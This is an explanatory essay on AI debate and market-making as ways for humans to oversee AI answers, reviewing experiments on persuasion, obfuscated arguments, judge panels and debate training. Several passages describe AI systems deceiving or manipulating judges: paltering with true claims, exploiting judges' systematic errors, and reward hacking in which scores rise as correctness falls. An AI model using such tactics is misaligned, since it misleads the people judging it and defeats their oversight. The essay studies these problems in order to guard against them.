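The name comes from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay out if something happens. Suppose a share that pays £1 if the answer is "yes" costs 40p, and a share in "no" costs 60p. A trader who can raise the probability of "yes" to 60% buys "yes" and expects a 50% profit. If she can lower it to 20%, she buys "no" and expects a profit of about 33%. She can profit by moving the price in either direction, so when nobody can profit by moving it, the price already reflects the effect of every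 action anyone could take, including those nobody has taken. Hubinger replaces the actions with arguments, and the price becomes the probability a person would give after hearing all of them.

This removes the trader's reward for the misleading reply. Once the market maker has learned that the remark about errands fails as soon as someone mentions the sister, the remark no longer moves its prediction. The trader also has no side to defend. Hubinger thinks this is an advantage over debate, in which the judge sees only the best arguments for two positions.

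The trader has to be short-sighted, or *myopic*, for the procedure to work. It must care only about the reward for its current argument. An older proposal by the researcher Katja Grace would have paid a liar whenever the liar's information changed the listener's mind, and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, decided that it wouldn't work because the liar would split the information into tiny pieces. With made-up numbers for the detective story, early in training:

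| Trader's arguments about Edwin | Predictions | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| The order book and the visit to the sister, together | 30% → 95% | 65 points |
| The order book, then the errands, then the visit | 30% → 80% → 45% → 95% | 50 + 35 + 50 = 135 points |

A trader who wants the largest total movement makes the judge change their mind twice needlessly, while one who wants the largest immediate movement gives the whole case at once, because that moves the judge 65 points instead of 50.

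### Objections to market making

Readers who commented on the post doubted that the predictions would settle. One pointed out that if the trader can always say something that makes the person change their answer, the predictions will never settle on one answer, even when the original answer was true. The commenter thought the trader probably could do this. In that case, at best the models would settle into a partly random pattern, with the market maker giving the true answer only some of the time. This is the same objection as the one to the reversal test, applied to a longer series of reversals.

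Hubinger answered that an argument that briefly convinces the person earns nothing in the long run if another argument would change her mind back, and he expected that such an argument would usually exist.

He conceded, however, that a settled verdict may still be wrong. Even if the model reported exactly what the person would believe at the end, he wasn't sure the answer would be good, because some incorrect arguments might be "just more convincing to the human than any good/correct argument", even after the person had heard every counterargument. He thought market making would probably do better here than debate, but he didn't hold this view strongly. If he is right to worry, the verdict that survives all further argument could be false and indistinguishable from a true one.

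A commenter described a simpler way to settle on a false verdict. The trader's first argument might manipulate the person into adopting an extreme view and not reading the rest. Every later prediction would then match that view, since she would read nothing that could change it. The proof that only one verdict can survive does not rule this out. The commenter noted that debate seems to have the same weakness.

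Other objections concerned time. Suppose a person wants to know how many of 1,000 coins landed heads. She has time to look at only ten, one at a time, and assumes that half of the rest are heads. If 900 are heads and the trader shows her ten coins at random, she will see about nine heads and estimate 9 + 495 = 504. Whatever the trader shows her, her estimate stays between 495 and 505. A market maker that perfectly predicted her final view would be wrong by almost 400 coins, although every argument she heard was true.

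The commenter who raised the coins also argued that the trader would do better to reveal them at random than to let the market maker learn the answer in advance. Hubinger replied that a trader that considered how its habits shape the market maker's predictions would not be short-sighted in the sense he required.

Debate can sometimes save time where market making can't. Suppose the person wants the total of a thousand numbers but can add only two at a time. In a debate, two arguers can use the trick that Alice and Bob used with the prime numbers to reach a single checkable number in about ten steps. In market making, the person has no reason to believe the trader's claimed total for half the list, so she would need to see roughly a thousand numbers.

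Hubinger suggested letting the trader cite the market maker's own answers to smaller questions. If the market maker is already right about each half of the list, the person only has to add two numbers. But such an argument can be circular. The trader might support "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the market maker's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, then support that by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. A person who could check only the algebra would find both steps valid. The method works if each claim rests on simpler ones, down to something the person can check. The objector thought that outside arithmetic it is often unclear which claim is simpler.

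Some questions may take longer to settle than anyone has. A commenter asked what would happen if someone put the question "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" to an educated person in 1690. People have argued about it for centuries without settling it. If the models stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the prediction would depend on that person's background and psychology, and might be close to random. Hubinger said he meant the models to stop only when the predictions settle. He couldn't say what a market maker would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any it saw in training. The commenter was worried about urgent decisions, which people must make long before their views settle.

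### A test without human judges

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version without people, in which copies of the same AI model acted as market maker and trader. The market maker gave an answer, its reasons and a probability. The trader then argued for whatever would change that probability most. The exchange ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and final answers across 16 models and five sets of questions on facts, common sense and ethics.

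Accuracy improved on average. Alibaba's Qwen models improved most, gaining between 6 and 10 percentage points on each question set. OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models gained 5 points or less, and both lost about a point on questions about justice. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Medium-sized models gained most, perhaps because small ones couldn't follow the arguments and large ones were already right more often.

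These results show that some models correct themselves when they have to answer objections. They give little evidence about which verdict survives all argument, because ten rounds between copies of one model are a small sample of the possible arguments. The stopping rule was also loose. Predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64 would end the exchange because they lie within 0.2 of each other, even though the verdict has just changed and the number is still rising. Gho and colleagues say their experiments assumed good faith on both sides and did not explore deceptive traders, which matter most here.

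### Mistakes that nobody can find

In the cases so far, somebody could always answer the bad argument. *Debate update* (2020), by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, describes *obfuscated arguments*, which nobody can answer because neither the arguer nor her opponent can tell where the error is.

Suppose a friend defends Mrs Pell's guilt with a timetable of a hundred entries, showing where everyone in the house was minute by minute. Together the entries imply that only Mrs Pell could have entered the study, but one entry is wrong. The critic knows that Edwin did it, so he knows there is a mistake, but he can't find it. If he challenges ten entries at random, there is a 90% chance that all ten are correct. If they are, the judge sees him lose ten disputes in a row and sides with the friend.

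In the case built on seven claims, each claim was openly doubtful, and a critic could expose the weakness by multiplying the probabilities. Here every entry in the timetable looks solid, so the critic can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a timetable with no errors. A judge will either accept the complaint and reject every long argument, including the sound ones, or dismiss it and accept this one.

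Questioning the friend won't help either, because she doesn't know which entry is wrong. In Dung's terms, an argument exists that would defeat the timetable, but it never appears in the framework because nobody can produce it. The timetable would fall if the judge heard every possible argument, but a real judge can only test it against the arguments people are able to make, and it survives all of those.

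### Putting a number on each step

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One arguer, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how probable each smaller claim is, without finding a flaw. The prover may then object that his estimate for one claim is too high or too low. The two argue about that claim in the same way, until they reach one that the judge can settle.

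With the timetable, the estimator can give every entry a probability of 99%. If the errors are independent, the whole case then has a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

which isn't enough to convict Mrs Pell. To do better, the prover has to show that he has underrated some particular entry. She doesn't know which one is wrong, so on average any entry she picks is about as reliable as he said, and she gains nothing by objecting. He has answered an argument without locating its flaw.

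The same move would work against a timetable with no errors, so the proof needs an assumption. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the prover can find a *stable* argument for a true claim, one whose conclusion stays the same under very small changes in the estimates. The table compares an argument that needs all of a hundred claims with one that needs any ninety of them, treating the claims as independent.

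| Estimate for each claim | Probability of the conclusion if it needs all 100 | Probability if it needs any 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 13% | over 99.9% |

The argument that can spare ten claims is stable because it still succeeds if an estimator is slightly too pessimistic about each claim. For the argument that needs all hundred, the prover would have to show that a claim deserves 100% instead of 99%, which is very hard even when the claim is true.

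If a stable argument exists, an honest arguer can win with about as much computing effort as her opponent uses. If none exists, a dishonest arguer still can't gain an advantage, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but an honest one may be unable to establish a true claim. This is a mathematical proof that assumes the judge settles the final small claims correctly.

Many true claims that people care about have only fragile arguments to support them. Edwin's alibi, for example, held only if ten separate things were all true. If each of the ten has a 95% probability, the alibi is about 60% likely, but if each has a 90% probability, it is about 35% likely. Both estimates sound fair, but they lead to opposite verdicts.

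## Can rules on what each side may say make a reversal informative?

The reversal test can be repaired by letting the exchange continue, or by keeping the critic's single reply and restricting what it may contain, much as courts exclude some kinds of evidence. A reversal is evidence of a mistake only if critics reverse wrong verdicts more often than right ones, so a rule helps if it hinders attacks on right verdicts more than attacks on wrong ones. Researchers have tested several such rules, some with people and some only with AI judges.

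### Allowing only true statements

In their third experiment on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues tried the simplest rule by telling the ordinary GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate arguments. It talked with 818 Americans who were unsure about a theory. As before, an AI model scored the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Accuracy when arguing against the theory | Accuracy when arguing for it | Fall in belief | Rise in belief |
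|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (safeguards removed) | 79 | 70 | 12.1 points | 13.7 points |
| Second (ordinary model) | 89 | 77 | 12.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Third (ordinary model, true claims only) | 91 | 90 | 11.2 points | 4.8 points |

The rule barely reduced the model's effect when the model argued against a conspiracy theory, but cut that effect by more than half when the model argued for one.

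Part of that loss came from the model changing sides. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it didn't really do so. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations, which lowered the average.

The figures imply that belief rose by about 8 points in the conversations where the model kept to its side. Costello and colleagues describe the effect in these conversations as 67% smaller than in the second experiment. That would leave a rise of only about 4 points, too small to give an overall average of 4.8 once the conversations that lowered belief are counted. They also report that, in comparable conversations, the model was 3.2 points less effective when arguing for the theory than against it, which does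 fit a rise of about 8.

So a persuader who says only true things can still move unsure people toward a badly supported belief, by perhaps two thirds as much as before. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead. Besides leaving out context, the model could combine two true claims to imply a false one. A fact-checker who scores claims one at a time won't catch either tactic, and would give the remark that Mrs Pell places the family's orders a score of 100.

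When 30 of 100 verdicts are wrong, critics have to reverse wrong verdicts more than about 2.3 times as often as right ones before a reversed verdict is more likely to have been wrong than right. The overall shifts in the third experiment had almost exactly that ratio (11.2 to 4.8). Among only the conversations where the model kept to its side, the ratio was about 1.4. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured average shifts among unsure people, not reversed verdicts.

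The model's changes of side may be more useful than its arguments. The model failed to make its case 14.6% of the time when it had to support a conspiracy theory and 0.7% of the time when it had to oppose one. If the theories are mostly false, a critic who gives up under this rule is about twenty times as likely to be attacking a right verdict as a wrong one. But critics rarely give up, and a model probably gives up on claims it would itself call false, so the signal is only as reliable as the model's own opinions.

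Somebody also has to enforce the rule. When told to be accurate, GPT-4o could raise the accuracy of its claims for conspiracy theories from 77 to 90, so it could evidently identify some of the doubtful ones. A human critic who repeats a false rumour they believe would break the rule without knowing it, and the judge would need a fact-checker to notice.

### Treating silence as a bad sign

A judge who can't stop a speaker from leaving things out can still draw conclusions from the omissions. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, by the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986), studies a decision maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold information but can't lie, because the decision maker can verify whatever they reveal.

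Suppose Edwin took an evening train on the day of the theft and kept the ticket, which shows the time he left the village. It could show six, seven, eight or nine o'clock, all equally likely. The will disappeared at about nine, so the earlier the train, the better for him. If the reader saw the ticket, they would think him 90% likely to be innocent if it showed six, 70% for seven, 50% for eight and 10% for nine. He can show the ticket or hide it, but he can't alter it.

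A reader who draws no conclusion from his silence takes the average of the four, which is 55%. So Edwin shows a ticket for six or seven and hides one for eight or nine. The real ticket is for nine, and he gains 45 points by hiding it.

A reader who thinks about his silence does better. She knows that an innocent-looking ticket would have been on the table already:

| What silence could mean | Chance that Edwin is innocent | Tickets he would do better to show |
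|---|---|---|
| Six, seven, eight or nine | 55% | Six and seven |
| Eight or nine | 30% | Eight |
| Nine | 10% | |

By the end, she can infer exactly what the ticket says from his silence, though nobody has argued against him. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary under these conditions.

The conditions are demanding. The judge must be strategically sophisticated, meaning that she reasons about why people tell her things, and well informed about the relevant facts and what the parties want. Here she has to know that there is a ticket, that Edwin has it, what might be written on it and which verdict he prefers. If the judge is unsophisticated or badly informed, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally enough to bring out the relevant information either. They make an exception for parties whose interests are sufficiently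 opposed, since each then has a reason to reveal what the other hides. A critic who wants the reader to blame Edwin would mention the ticket. But in a reversal test, nobody speaks after the critic to point out what she has left out.

The people in the conspiracy experiments had little reason to be suspicious of what the AI left out. They knew they were talking to an AI assistant, but the researchers didn't tell them beforehand that it had a side to defend. A judge in a reversal test can know that the critic's job is to attack, which satisfies one of the conditions. Such a judge would probably discount one-sided facts more heavily, though none of these experiments tested this.

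A judge often doesn't know how many arguments an adviser has. *Strategic Argumentation* covers this case, assuming that the decision maker can verify each argument the adviser presents. A biased adviser exaggerates in favour of the option he prefers, but he doesn't suppress all the unfavourable information. Presumably, admitting a few weak points makes him look more like an honest adviser. The judge can then infer some of what an adviser is hiding from his silence, but not all of it.

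Limits on speaking time cause a different problem. In the example of the lamp, which was lit only if exactly one of two switches was up, Ann spoke last and revealed one switch that was up. Both were up, so the lamp was dark. Even a judge who asked herself why Ann had chosen that fact would go wrong. Ann had time for only one fact and would have revealed the same thing whether one switch or both were up, so the judge should be about 95% sure that the lamp was lit (0.18 ÷ 0.19).

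### Holding each side to its answer

A liar who can change the story as the argument develops is harder to catch. Irving and colleagues measured how much harder in a 2018 experiment in which every participant was a machine. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two AI players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them.

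In one version, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. In the other, the liar had to name a wrong digit before the first pixel was revealed and stick to it.

| Pixels the judge saw | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy after a debate, liar free to adapt | Accuracy after a debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With six pixels, about half of the gain came from the debate and half from the commitment. The commitment rule made the judge's task easier as well as the liar's harder, because a judge who knows the two candidate digits can ignore the other eight. The scoring still favored the liar, since the researchers let it try all nine wrong digits and counted a win if any of them succeeded.

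Commitment also removed most of the advantage of moving last. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first, a gap of 14 points. With commitment, it won 90.4% and 87.4%, a gap of 3 points. This matters for a test in which the critic always speaks last.

Another rule of the game applied to both players but seems to have hurt the honest one. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, never blank ones. Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and Irving and colleagues think the rule is probably why. If blank pixels had been allowed, an honest player could have refuted a false 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

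Irving and colleagues propose that a debater who changes their answer in a natural-language debate should lose. In their vacation example, if Alice had responded to Bob's case for Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska.

When there are only two possible answers, the critic in the reversal test has to defend the one her opponent didn't choose. If the first friend says Edwin, the second has to say Mrs Pell. She can still adapt her reasons, because she hears her opponent's argument before choosing them. Carro and colleagues restricted reasons by requiring each debater to keep to the general belief behind its answer, so that the two sides wouldn't drift into agreement. Their debates reversed people's wrong verdicts about twice as often as right ones, but they ran no debates without the requirement, so we can't tell whether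 it contributed to the difference.

The closest human version of the pixel game is an informal one that Irving and colleagues built as a website. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a third has to decide which it is. The two debaters talk freely, and each may reveal a single pixel. One might say, truthfully, that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The other then has to give another explanation for the green, perhaps a blade of grass, and explain why there is no green just above it. The researchers report that lying was extremely difficult for players who knew how to play, but they gave no figures and left a formal experiment for later. They also noted that someone convinced by this game could still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

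### Penalties and warnings

The rules can also apply to the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest telling judges to punish any misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. Debaters then have a reason to avoid tricks, since a single exposed one might lose them the debate. Michael and colleagues expect a norm of penalising exposed lies to become more useful as debaters get stronger. But a dishonest debater can convince the judge that the honest one has lied, and the honest debater is then penalised.

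Judges can penalize a rhetorical device only if they notice it. After the judges in the mystery debates gave their verdicts, Liu and colleagues asked them whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of those who read a debate in which one side used a rhetorical device, only 88 (30%) correctly identified that side. These 88 sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Only 33 judges (11%) could also name the device. They sided with its user 46% of the time, compared with 60% for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance.

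The obvious explanation is that people discount a trick when they spot it. But judges gave their verdicts before they were asked about bias, so they may have been more willing to call a side biased because they had just rejected it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to warn some judges about the tricks before the debate and compare their verdicts with those of judges who got no warning.

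Even if the warning worked, it wouldn't necessarily help judges find the truth, because the true and false sides used the devices equally often. A judge immune to rhetoric would treat those debates like the plain ones, in which people did no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding, but say that this needs testing. Such a checklist might do more than a warning, because it directs attention to the evidence as well as away from the tricks.

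### Asking several judges

Irving and colleagues also suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. Carro and colleagues simulated this with their human data by sorting people who had read a debate into small groups and counting each group's answers. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 45.8% and 65.3% when confident answers were given more weight. Both gains were statistically reliable, although the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 72 groups.

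Most of the improvement came from the debate. Individuals in the combined data were right 61.3% of the time after reading one, so a simple vote added about one percentage point and weighting votes by confidence added about four. Weighting probably helped because judges' confidence after a debate tracked their accuracy. Judges who said they were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time.

A panel affects the reversal test by changing the two reversal rates. Suppose eleven judges accept an argument, hear the critic's reply, and then decide independently. The panel's verdict reverses if at least six change their minds. The lower row of the table uses the rates at which GPT-5 reversed confident verdicts in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues.

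| One judge: wrong verdicts reversed | One judge: right verdicts reversed | Ratio | Panel: wrong verdicts reversed | Panel: right verdicts reversed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 75% | 25% | 3.1 |
| 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 98% | 82% | 1.2 |

The panel makes a reversal much more informative when a typical critic reverses most wrong verdicts and a minority of right ones. If the critic usually succeeds whether the verdict was right or wrong, majority voting doesn't help, and a very large panel would reverse every verdict.

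A stricter rule makes a reversal informative in the second case. If the panel reverses its verdict only when at least nine of its eleven members change their minds, then at GPT-5's rates it would reverse 55% of wrong verdicts and 16% of right ones, a ratio of 3.4. But choosing nine as the threshold requires knowing roughly how persuasive the critic is, and measuring that again requires questions with known answers.

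These calculations assume that judges err independently and that every right verdict is equally easy to reverse. A rate of 63% could instead mean that nearly all judges give up certain right verdicts and hardly any give up the others. If all eleven readers assume that the name in an order book belongs to whoever placed the order, they will all misread the locksmith's entry, and adding another hundred readers who share that assumption won't correct the error.

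Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata's central argument in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), as Carro and colleagues summarise it, is that judges who make systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, because a debater can learn the errors and exploit them. A jury of varied members might reduce the risk, since a trick that works on one member may fail on another, but enlarging a jury whose members share a bias would not remove the bias.

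Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges made from copies of one model, with most of the copies given the same false belief. Voting preserved the mistake, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably help. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues didn't compare diverse and similar panels of people, so the benefit of diversity remains a prediction for human juries.

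They also point out that their debaters defended statements somebody else had chosen, so their results describe an average debate. A debater who could pick her own claims would look for the ones that judges get wrong, and Voudouris and colleagues regard that worst case as the crucial one.

### Training the arguers

Rules applied during training can shape how a model argues. If a model earns a reward whenever it convinces a judge, it will learn to say whatever convinces the judge, true or not. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns high rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. The training experiments below all used AI judges, so they show how training affects arguers but give no evidence about people.

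In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about stories the judge couldn't read. The better a model became at winning, the more its debates helped the judge find the right answer, though the effect was small. Training models to defend an assigned answer with no opponent worked less well. The researchers give three reasons: the judge never learns how strong the other answer is, can't compare the two cases side by side, and is easier to exploit when nobody objects.

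Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compared the two kinds of training on mathematics problems. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains one model using another model's scores as rewards.) When they trained a single model to earn high scores from an AI judge, its scores kept rising, but its share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell.

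In the debates, a player called Alice gave a solution, Bob criticised it and Alice replied, each within 150 words. Kenton and colleagues found that with this training, the judge's scores and the share of correct answers rose together. An important difference from the reversal test is that Alice can answer a bad criticism before the judge decides.

Having an opponent doesn't remove a debater's incentive to exploit the judge. In 2026, L. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical reasoning with a weaker AI judge. According to Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

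A critic trained to reverse verdicts would face a stronger version of the same incentive, since training would reward overturning a right verdict as much as a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues could tell when training went wrong because the mathematics problems had answer keys. On questions without answer keys, trainers would see only how often the judge was convinced, and that rate rose whether or not the answers improved.
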